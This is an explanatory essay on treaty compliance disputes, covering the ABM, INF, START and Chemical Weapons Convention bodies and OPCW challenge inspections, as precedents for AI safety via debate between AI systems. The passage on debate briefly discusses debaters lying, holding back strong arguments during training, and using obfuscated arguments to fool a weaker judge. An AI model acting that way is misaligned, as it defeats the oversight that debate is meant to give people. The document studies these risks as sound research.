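# Arms-control compliance disputes as precedents for machine debate

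## How states argue about treaty compliance, and how two AI systems could

A compliance dispute is a disagreement between members of a treaty over whether one of them has broken it. Since 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have taken such disputes over nuclear weapons to small joint commissions that meet in private. Members of the chemical weapons treaty take theirs to a permanent organisation in The Hague. AI safety researchers, working on an unrelated problem, have proposed answering hard questions by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. In a compliance dispute, each rival state could have an AI system argue its side, and an AI judge that both states had inspected would decide between them.

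### Five agreements and the bodies that served them

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. Each could keep two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019) explains that a large radar in the interior could track missiles passing overhead and guide interceptors to them. Each side monitored the other through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere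 with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. The treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where the parties could raise questions about compliance and supply information "on a voluntary basis". The United States later withdrew, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002, according to the American non-profit NTI.

SALT I, the first round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, produced a second agreement on the same day, on offensive missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) ran for five years. It stopped both sides from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. It also forbade converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, although the negotiators had never agreed what a heavy missile was. On the day of signing, the American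 delegation put its own definition on record and regretted that the Soviet delegation would not accept a common one. Questions about compliance went to the SCC, which therefore started work without an agreed meaning for one of its rules.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty text at the Reagan Library (1987) gave the two sides three years to destroy them. It also allowed 13 years of inspections on each other's soil, up to 20 a year at first, and round-the-clock monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country. The treaty's joint body, the Special Verification Commission (SVC), met whenever either side asked. After the inspections ended in 2001, the two sides relied on satellites and other remote sensors to check compliance. The treaty ended in August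 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991), in force from 1994 to 2009, capped long-range missiles, heavy bombers and the warheads they carried, and required each side to broadcast the measurements its missiles made during test flights. Podvig and Woolf put the resulting cut in warheads at close to half. The treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) handled disputes and filled in rules that the negotiators had left open. For example, the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* left the JCIC to agree on part of the rule for how many warheads to count on a new missile with a front section of fundamentally new design. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia and the United States in the JCIC.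 The New START treaty of 2010 has a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC).

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy, under international verification, any they have. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, counted 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the convention through a Conference of all the members, an Executive Council of member governments, and a Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

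The OPCW differs from the four bilateral commissions in who decides. As Podvig and Woolf stress, the Soviet-American treaties set up no independent organisation to collect data, rule on disputes or enforce the rules. Each government analysed the evidence and reached its own conclusion. A consultative commission, as such bilateral bodies are generally called, gave the governments a place to ask questions and bargain over answers. It could decide only what both sides accepted. A party that remained unsatisfied could complain in public, take the matter to a summit or leave the treaty.

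Members of the OPCW can be outvoted. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference is supposed to seek consensus on matters of substance, but if there is none after 24 hours, it decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Executive Council plays the main part in determining compliance, and it can draw on technical work by inspectors who answer to neither accuser nor accused. But the voters are governments with alliances and grudges, and Trapp and Tang note that members may still make their own assessments from their own sources. So the OPCW has neutral fact-finders and political judges, while the bilateral commissions had neither neutral fact-finders nor any judges. Machine debate would add an impartial judge, which none of these bodies has had of its own. The closest equivalent is an outside body, the International Court of Justice, to which members of the convention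 can refer a dispute only if both sides consent.

### How a machine debate runs

In a machine debate, two AI systems argue opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, designed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check directly. Their game has five parts:

1. Both systems, called debaters, receive a question.
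2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each towards whatever wins.

An argument about a holiday shows how two AI systems could narrow a dispute. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge now has one small fact to weigh instead of a list of each place's merits. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify. The exchange stops when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

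An example from arithmetic shows more exactly why a lie should be hard to keep up. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers lie below a trillion, which is far too many for the judge to count. The debater must also give the count for each half of the range, and if the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. The opponent points to a false one, the debater splits that half again, and after about forty rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to check the addition along the way and test whether that last number is prime. If the debater gave the true total, the opponent has nothing to point to.

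Irving and colleagues relied on a general version of this idea, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every step of an argument, while the opponent can choose the weakest one to attack. They argued that if the claim holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can once training has settled and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. They called the claim empirical, since it might hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

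Debate also needs evidence that nobody can fake. Debaters can reveal small pieces of a document or picture too large for the judge to read, but this works only if they cannot fake the pieces. Irving and colleagues give the example of a tossed coin that nobody uncovers. The judge will learn nothing about how it landed, however long two debaters argue about whether it was heads or tails.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since sketched a fuller case for expecting honesty from systems trained by debate, which depends on several conditions. The debaters must not hold back strong arguments during training. The human judgements that training imitates must usually reward correct answers. The procedure must also cope with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. The institute has a variant of debate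 meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, but it does not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on these lines. The sketch also covers only low-stakes settings, in which a few wrong answers do little harm. It therefore does not cover treaty disputes in which one wrong verdict that a nuclear power has broken a treaty could do great harm.

### The treaty version

In the treaty version, each state supplies one debater. The jointly inspected judge is an AI system whose weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output), training and behaviour both states have examined and accepted. An AI judge is close to the original design, since Irving and colleagues already expected that human time would run short and that models trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates. The treaty version adds the requirement that two hostile governments accept the same model.

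Suppose state A charges that state B has more than 100 interceptor launchers at its permitted site. A's debater counts 112 in satellite images. B's debater replies that twelve of them are mock-ups for training crews. A's debater picks one of the twelve and points to a power cable running into it. The judge now has to decide only whether one object in one photograph is a launcher or a mock-up, and the inventors intended this kind of narrowing. If B's debater says instead that A has doctored the photograph, the debaters no longer have shared evidence to argue from, as with the covered coin.

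The treaty version also lacks some of the features that made honesty likely in the original game. Irving and colleagues planned to train debaters by self-play, in which a system practises against a copy of itself, so that the two are about equally skilled. Rival states would build their debaters separately, so one might be better. Debaters in the original game also choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In a treaty dispute, each government would assign its debater an answer, and would be unlikely to use a debater that might concede in its opening statement. This removes most of the hope that both sides will end up telling the truth, and leaves the more modest hope that the side defending the truth will find it easier to persuade the judge.

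Debate's scoring also fits treaty disputes poorly, because a debate has one winner and treaty partners are only partly opponents. Podvig and Woolf found that the commissions worked best when both governments wanted to avoid a political fight and looked for a solution together. A procedure that always has to end with a winner could produce a verdict that neither government wanted.

Neither this work on debate nor two surveys of how states might verify agreements about AI report a trial of the treaty version. The closest idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a "mutually trusted AI system" that would test each country's models without revealing their secrets to the other side. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very useful but say it depends on favourable developments in AI technology. *Verifying International Agreements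 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. None of the six is a debate, and many of the technologies involved have yet to be built or seriously tested. Anyone designing the treaty version today can draw on laboratory work on debate and the history of human disputes.

### What the historical record can support

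There are few compliance disputes to learn from, and those in the literature are a lopsided sample. Podvig and Woolf study three, two of which ended well and one of which led to the end of the treaty. They acknowledge in a footnote that they left out the concerns Moscow raised, but expect their conclusions to hold for those too. They may be right, but their three cases can't show it, because all three began with American suspicions.

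The records are also partly secret. Under the State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the JCIC's work was confidential, while documents recording its agreements were open unless the parties chose otherwise. Outsiders can therefore often read what the parties agreed on but not the arguments that led there, which are the part a machine debate would replace. Much of the material that did become public comes from the American side. A routine example is the State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), in which the American delegation thanks Russia for responding to worries about inspectors flying in AN-12 aircraft not equipped for passengers.

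The true answer is known in only some of the disputes, which is the hardest limit on measuring accuracy. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that its radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the ABM Treaty, but Russia has never made such an admission about its cruise missile. Podvig and Woolf thought the American evidence about the missile was by all indications convincing, but when they wrote, Washington had shown it only to some allies, not to Moscow or the public. The record is therefore too incomplete to establish how often the old procedures reached the right answer, or to compare the commissions' success rate with that of machine debate. It is more useful for finding where an argument broke down, for example over a vague rule or over evidence that one side would not share.

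Podvig and Woolf conclude that whether a dispute ended well depended mainly on how committed the parties were to arms control. If they are right, some failures that look procedural would have happened under any procedure, even with a better judge.

### The steps of a dispute

A dispute that runs its full course goes through six steps, though real ones skip some and repeat others.

1. Charge: one party states that another's conduct may break the treaty. The accused may reply with a counter-charge.
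2. Question: the parties fix what they disagree about, down to the object and the clause. Two debaters cannot argue opposite answers until both have the same question.
3. Evidence: each side chooses what to show, knowing that a sharp photograph also tells the other side how good the camera is.
4. Exchange: the parties, or their debaters, argue. This lasts only as long as both governments keep taking part.
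5. Judge: somebody makes a finding, which is a decision on whether the conduct occurred and whether the treaty forbids it. In the bilateral commissions each government made its own. In a machine debate the jointly inspected judge would make one for both.
6. Settlement: the parties agree what to do next, with or without a finding. They may dismantle something, rewrite a rule or accept an explanation and carry on.

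## Bringing a charge: the chemical weapons challenge inspection

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other member must let the inspectors in. Gade, a former chief inspector at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, considered it the most significant part of the convention (Gade 2013). No member is known to have requested one. Machine debate could also go unused, and even an excellent judge is no use if no government brings a charge.

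### Who may accuse

Only governments can start a case, so the Technical Secretariat may not open an investigation on its own. The Director-General repeated this in an October 2025 statement to the Executive Council, while expressing great concern at the growing number of alleged chemical attacks (OPCW, 2025).

Article IX of the convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets the rules for accusers. Members should try to settle doubts by consultation first, but they don't have to. An accuser sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request names the accused state, the kind of site, the treaty provision at stake and the reasons for suspicion. The accuser can give the exact location later, which preserves some surprise. There is no standard of proof. Tucker (2002) points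 out in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a "concern" is enough. Tucker's report records a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries talked through an invented case.

The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. An annex to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) gives 24 hours, but the treaty text gives 12. Stopping a request takes the votes of three quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Absences and abstentions therefore help the accuser. If the Council fails to meet in time, the inspection goes ahead. The workshop's experts thought a blocking vote extremely unlikely.

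An accuser who abuses this right risks little. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the request was an abuse. If it was, the Council must examine whether the accuser should pay any of the inspection's costs. Article IX contains no other specific penalty.

### The clock

The timetable is set out in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most of it is counted from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry.

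| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The Director-General confirms receipt within 1 hour. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the accused state which site the team will inspect. |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives at the point of entry. |
| Hour 12 | By now the accused state must be recording the vehicles that leave the site. |
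| Hour 24 | By now it must have accepted the perimeter in the request or proposed another. |
| Hour 36 | By now the team must have reached the perimeter. |
| Hour 108 | By now the accused state must have let the team inside. |
| Up to 84 hours more | The team inspects. It can stay longer only if the accused state agrees. |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report. |
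| 20 days after the inspection | The accused state receives a draft of the final report and may ask for changes. |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits the final report. |

The gap between hours 36 and 108 leaves time to negotiate the perimeter. The accused state can propose an alternative to the one requested, and if 72 hours of negotiation fail, its version becomes final. The new perimeter must contain the whole of the old one, so the state can enlarge the area but can't exclude a suspicious building. Tucker's experts saw that a larger area would keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings at first and give a cheating state more places to hide things.

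With the minimum notice, the accused state has 120 hours (five days) between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in. Until the inspectors reach the perimeter, the state itself monitors the site's exits, a procedure that, according to Tucker, the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility". After that, inspectors may search departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. Under these conditions, the state could easily empty a filing cabinet but would struggle to clear out a large chemical plant.

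The accusing state may send an observer to the inspection. The accused state can refuse to admit them, but the final report must then record the refusal. Observers may stay in touch with their embassy and advise the inspectors, who can ignore the advice. In one British rehearsal, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of things to find out. The hosts shut the observer in a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

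### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see. The rules for this, called managed access, let the inspected state protect unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The hosts may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, or let only one inspector into a sensitive room. Wherever they refuse full access, they must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way, such as lifting part of a cover, that the hidden item has nothing to do with the charge.

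Tucker's experts warned against treating managed access as a cure-all, because it offers inspectors almost nothing. They also criticised an OPCW rule requiring inspectors to use software that hides part of a chemical analysis to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, the software reports only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals is present. The chemist can't tell whether the match is exact or even whether the machine works. An agent missing from the convention's lists would not show up at all.

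In the workshop's invented case, the hosts let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If only one room held the evidence, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of picking it. Random choice works better for identical bunkers, because a violation would probably fill many of them. Several experts would have let the inspectors walk past all 15 rooms with the doors open before choosing five.

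The duty that comes with managed access would suit a machine debate. A debater could keep a document secret, but would then have to give the judge another way to answer the question. Without this duty, an inspected state could defeat any charge by classifying the evidence.

### What the rehearsals tested

By 2002 at least eight countries had held mock challenge inspections: Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British concluded from theirs that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who were too helpful.

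Other rehearsals revealed practical problems. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but no Portuguese and understood about three quarters of what they heard. At a chemical plant, the shift changed during the inspection and dozens of vehicles left at once, so the inspectors watched only the large trucks. Briefings at American military sites tended to be as uninformative as possible. The OPCW's staff estimated that a team could analyse only five to seven samples on site in the time allowed.

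These exercises used teams of about ten, while the workshop's invented case needed 30. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, and in May 2025 it ran complex scenarios with live chemical agents for 13 inspectors in Slovakia. Rehearsals can test whether inspectors would cope once they arrive, but the procedure has failed at an earlier step that rehearsals can't test, which is whether a government would dare to send them.

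### Why nobody has asked

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Nor had anyone requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other formal inquiry. News reports from 2026 show no sign of a change. Inspectors who found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria that May had the backing of the Syrian authorities, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In November, Фенин's *Следствие везли* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that Moscow regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and hopes OPCW experts will visit in 2027.

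One common explanation for why states do not request challenge inspections is the stigma of accusing another state. Two cases count against the simplest version of this explanation, because the governments made accusations but did not request an inspection that might have tested them. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly and publicly accused Iran of violating the convention. Iran denied it, and the United States never requested an inspection. Cuba made a similar charge about the American base at Guantanamo Bay and did not request one either.

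Some of the stigma may attach to the procedure itself. Tucker's experts expected many countries to see a request made without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face". They also thought that five years without a request had made the first one a much bigger step. If so, the procedure gets harder to use the longer it goes unused, and the problem may have grown in the more than two decades since they met.

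Fear of a clean result fits the evidence better. The experts doubted that inspectors would ever find filled munitions, because a guilty state would rather refuse them entry than face proof of a violation. They expected at most a "whiff of cordite". Yet the long wait had led people to expect the first inspection to expose a violator. An accuser could be right about the violation but get an inconclusive report, which the accused state could then claim had cleared it.

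On 14 April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The OPCW had already inspected one of the sites, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, twice under a special arrangement, and had found no listed chemicals in its samples and no suspicious activity. Greengarden says those visits were a poor test because Syria learned of the first one on 19 January 2017 but did not admit the inspectors until 25 February, and even then they did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have cut that delay from five weeks to five days. But another clean report on Barzah would have been awkward for governments that were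 sure of their case. Even a store of chlorine would have proved little without a link to the attacks, because chlorine has many ordinary uses.

Discoveries since the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 suggest how misleading a clean report might have been. The weapons that inspectors found at undeclared sites in May 2026 included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors visited another undeclared site in 2026 because chemical weapons experts from Assad's government had revealed it the previous August (OPCW, 2026). These discoveries don't establish where the weapons were in 2018. But since a challenge request has to name a site, they show that an accuser could have been right that Syria was hiding chemical weapons and still have named the wrong place.

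The need to protect intelligence explains less than it seems to. An accuser does not have to reveal its sources, and it can pass details to the inspectors privately through its observer. But the inspectors need precise information to search well, and anything the Council receives is likely to leak. Tucker's experts therefore advised accusers to rely on press reports and other open sources as far as possible. When the three governments bombed buildings in Syria, they revealed which ones they suspected, but they may still have wanted to hide how they knew. The same worry shaped the INF missile dispute.

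The evidence on retaliation is thin. Tucker lists the possibility of a retaliatory inspection as one factor that would influence a request, and the worry is reasonable for any country with secret laboratories. But Iran and Syria could have demanded inspections of American sites whether or not the United States requested one first.

Less formal alternatives largely explain why members have not requested a challenge inspection in recent years. When reports of new chemical attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, the Director-General set up two special missions with the Syrian government's consent, one to look into the attacks and one to examine gaps in Syria's declaration. The OPCW has also run special operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Trapp thinks members avoided the formal procedures in Syria because the political risk was too high and because a botched first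 use might have damaged the procedures. But members had never negotiated rules for the special missions, so the missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could attack their methods. The missions also don't explain why members requested no challenge inspections in the convention's first 16 years, before the missions existed.

A little-known shortcut is the best test of whether an easier procedure would attract more charges. In 2013 the Council told the Secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council had no power to stop such an inspection. Trapp reports that no member ever used this route either. The evidence comes from only one country during one war, but it suggests that an easier procedure does little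 to encourage charges while accusers still fear the result.

Challenge inspections also face practical obstacles. By May 2025, 51 member states had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies for the team. Inspectors normally leave after seven years, so the organisation keeps losing people trained for challenge inspections, none of which has yet taken place.

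### Asking instead of accusing

Article IX also offers a milder way to raise a suspicion. Under its second paragraph, a member can ask another to explain something doubtful, and the other has 10 days to send enough information to resolve the doubt and explain how the information does so. A member can also send its question through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the member can ask for more, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the information. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the member can request a special session of the Conference.

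In October 2021, 45 members used the second paragraph of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention to question Russia about Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who had been poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in August 2020. Russia replied within days and countered with questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The 45 did not accept the reply as an answer. The procedure did get both sides to put something in writing on time, which the challenge inspection has never done, but nobody had the job of deciding whether either side had answered.

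A machine debate could fill this gap. Its judge could start with whether a given reply answers a given question, using documents that both sides already have, rather than with whether Russia poisoned Navalny. A government might accept a ruling on that narrower question more easily than a verdict of attempted murder.

Even polite questions warn a guilty state, which can then remove the evidence. Angry governments also skip them. After the Novichok poisonings in Salisbury in 2018, Britain demanded answers from Russia in ways that, according to Trapp, did not follow Article IX.

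### If a charge cost almost nothing

If a government could start a machine debate by sending one message, it would avoid the logistical obstacles of a challenge inspection, which needs aircraft, visas and a team of 30. A debate could not replace an inspection, because it can only weigh facts that somebody already has, and an inspection gathers new ones. But debates might help to decide which suspicions deserve an inspection.

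In a debate, an accuser's fear of losing would remain and might get worse. Each government can interpret an inconclusive inspection report as it likes, but a debate has a winner, and a government that had examined and accepted the judge would find the verdict hard to dismiss. An accuser with a true charge but weak evidence would therefore have good reason to keep quiet. The debate's rules could help by letting the judge answer "not shown" and stating in advance that this does not mean "innocent". Tucker's experts wanted accusers to say much the same about an inspection that found nothing.

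A government could also send a rival hundreds of questions and learn from the ones the rival's debater refused to answer. The safeguards in Article IX would not stop this, because a 12-hour vote can't keep up with hundreds of requests, and a threat to make the accuser pay means little when a debate costs almost nothing. A fixed quota, like the INF Treaty's cap on inspections, would work better. Each charge would use up part of the accuser's quota, and no one would have to judge the accuser's motives.

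Scheduled debates could remove the stigma. Trapp counted more than 7,000 OPCW inspections by 2019, most of them routine and none of them challenge inspections. Routine inspections are easier to accept partly because they deal mostly with sites that states have declared themselves, but also because every state receives them, so none is insulted. Regular use would also keep the procedure in working order, which is partly why Tucker's experts wanted one or two challenge inspections a year. Alternatively, an agreed signal, such as a satellite count above the treaty limit, could open a debate automatically without any government having to make an accusation, although a cheat would try to stay just below the level that triggers it.

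Most scheduled debates would concern innocent conduct, which would make their guilty verdicts less reliable. Suppose a judge is right nine times in ten, whichever side is telling the truth, and perhaps two of 100 scheduled questions concern a real violation. The judge would probably catch both, but it would also wrongly find a violation in about ten of the other 98, so roughly five in six of its guilty verdicts would be false. If governments instead brought 100 charges and half were true, the judge would convict 45 guilty parties and five innocent ones. These figures are invented, but for any judge that sometimes convicts the innocent, a larger share of guilty verdicts will be false when real violations are rare.

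A protocol could therefore use both kinds of debate, with different powers. A scheduled debate could lead, at most, to a request for more information or an inspection. Only a charge that a government chose to bring, using part of its quota, could lead to a finding of violation. The formal charge would still carry some stigma, but a government deciding whether to bring one would already know how its evidence had held up in a scheduled debate.

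## Agreeing what is being asked: the Standing Consultative Commission, 1973–1979

A government accused of violating a treaty can deny the conduct or argue that the treaty allows it. A photograph might show whether the conduct occurred, but not whether the treaty allows it. Many of the early disputes in the SCC were about what the treaties meant. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, Secretary of State Kissinger (1975) told President Ford that the doubts about Soviet compliance came mainly from the treaties' wording, since nobody could write language to cover everything the two sides might do.

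### The commission's charter and rules

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) prints along with the commission's regulations, gave the SCC seven tasks. The parties would use it to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", a phrase that let a government raise a worry without alleging a violation. They would also use it to:

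- exchange information voluntarily
- discuss unintended interference with each other's satellites and sensors
- discuss changes in the strategic situation
- agree how to dismantle weapons
- consider amendments
- consider further limits on arms

Everard, in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, stresses that the commission could neither find a party at fault nor order a remedy.

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session, as the American did in early 1975 to raise the first compliance questions. The commissioners took turns presiding. They gave each other notice of topics when they could, but either could raise anything within the commission's remit at a meeting or write to the other between sessions. Working groups prepared particular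 subjects. If the commissioners recorded a result, they did so in two copies, each in English and Russian, with both texts equally valid.

Neither delegation could improvise much. According to Everard, Soviet delegates worked from written directives and could not discuss anything outside them. The American delegates followed instructions that the president had approved, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). The delegates resembled debaters who are assigned an answer to defend.

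Most of the work was dull and concerned definitions. Minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) describe the last night of its third session. At half past ten on 18 June, the Soviet deputy telephoned Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner, with new wording from Moscow on where each side could break up old submarines. Graybeal accepted it after confirming that "plants" meant shipyards and that the American Atlantic coast included the Gulf of Mexico. In the small hours, the staffs matched the English and Russian texts of the procedures, and the commissioners initialled them. The one clear violation in the commission's early record was a later breach of these procedures.

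### How Washington screened a charge

Before the United States raised an issue, intelligence analysts compared what they had seen with the text of the agreements. A working group from several agencies reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the president decided. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as commissioner, told the senators in 1979 that there were few fixed criteria. A charge had to relate to an agreement in force. It should not endanger an intelligence source, annoy everyone over something trivial or use up more monitoring effort than the answer was worth. Graybeal added that officials had to think several moves ahead and look at America's own weapons programmes before accusing anyone.

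The screening stopped some mistaken charges. In 1975 there were reports that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites. Analysts traced the bright light to fires along broken gas pipelines, and the United States never raised the matter in Geneva. But screening also took time. The Soviet Union first tested its SS-19 missile in April 1973, and the United States did not complain until early 1975, partly because analysts had to calculate the missile's volume and partly because officials disagreed how to approach the issue.

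Senator John Glenn also worried that an administration that had just persuaded the country to accept a treaty would be reluctant to report violations of it. Graybeal replied that anyone who wanted the treaty to last would raise doubts early, before they grew. Kissinger's paper gives Glenn some support, since in it Kissinger told Ford not to give Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic, anything he could use against the next agreement. By then, however, the United States had put all four charges to the Soviet side.

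### The docket

The Senate committee printed the State Department's July 1979 report on the charges. The table covers 13 of the 14 cases and leaves out a Soviet complaint about leaks to the American press, which concerned the commission's privacy rule, not weapons. SALT II is the follow-on treaty the two governments signed in June 1979. The "1974 procedures" are the dismantling rules from the late-night session and a companion set for ABM systems.

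| What the accuser saw | Clause | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American charges** | | | |
| New Soviet silos, 1973 | Interim Agreement, Article I: no new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles | They are launch-control posts | False alarm. Washington closed the case in 1977. |
| More covers and nets around Soviet missile work, 1974 | Both agreements: no deliberate concealment that impedes monitoring | Test ranges are outside the Interim Agreement | Conduct curbed without admission. By early 1975 it was no longer spreading. |
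| The SS-19, much larger than the missile it replaced | Interim Agreement, Article II: no converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones | The agreed limit on silo size is enough | Rule rewritten in SALT II. |
| An SA-5 air-defence radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles, 1973–74 | ABM Treaty, Article VI: no testing of air defences "in an ABM mode" | No such test took place, and the treaty allows radars as range instruments | Conduct stopped without admission. Rule clarified in 1978. |
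| Surplus ABM test launchers, not fully dismantled although Moscow had reported them so | 1974 procedures | None recorded | Washington asked for accurate reports in future. |
| A new ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, 1975 | ABM Treaty, Article IV: test ranges must be "current or additionally agreed" | Kamchatka was already a range in 1972 | Rule clarified. The sides agreed which ranges counted. |
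| 41 old missile launchers past their dismantling deadline, 1976 | 1974 procedures: four months | Admitted, with a promise to finish by 1 June | Late compliance admitted. |
| A large net over a test silo, 1977 | Interim Agreement, Article V: no deliberate concealment | The agreement does not apply | Conduct stopped without admission. |
| **Soviet charges** | | | |
| Shelters over silos for Minuteman missiles, from 1973 | Interim Agreement, Article V | They keep out the weather | Conduct stopped without admission in 1979. Rule rewritten in SALT II. |
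| 177 disused Atlas and Titan-I launchers | 1974 procedures | They were obsolete before the agreement existed | Talks lapsed in 1975. SALT II exempted the launchers. |
| A new radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | ABM Treaty, Article III: ABM radars only at permitted sites | It is for early warning, tracking objects in space and monitoring treaties | False alarm, by the American account. |
| An ABM radar site in Montana, one detail of its dismantling in doubt | 1974 procedures | Photographs from before and after | False alarm, by the American account. |
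| New radars in Massachusetts and California, 1978 | ABM Treaty, Articles I and VI: no base for a national defence | They are for early warning, which the treaty allows | False alarm, by the American account. Moscow "took note". |

The Soviets may have made some of their charges only to match the number of American ones. Buchheim said that they insisted on roughly equal numbers of complaints so that Soviet conduct never dominated the agenda. Graybeal thought the Minuteman shelters were their only real concern. But both men were describing their opponents, and the State Department was defending its own side, so it is less certain than the table suggests that some of the Soviet charges were false alarms.

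### Two disputes about facts

Of the disputes before the Commission, the one over the silos came closest to a plain question of fact, because both sides knew what a launcher was. The evidence favoured the Soviet answer. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1975), General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Soviets had installed tunnels, underground buildings and a lot of electronics, which would have been a very expensive disguise. But the silos also had quick-opening doors. William Colby, the CIA's director, thought that if crews took six months to replace the equipment with missiles, the total could reach about 150.

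The United States asked the Soviets to destroy their old control posts and fit slower doors. The Soviets kept answering that American satellites could see what the silos were for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) complained that the State Department never said whether the old posts had been destroyed. By then the dispute had shifted to what the silos might become. Debaters could argue about the equipment in a silo at the time, but they could not prove that nobody would ever change it. Whoever writes a debate question has to specify whether it is about what a silo is now or what it could become, because the answers may differ.

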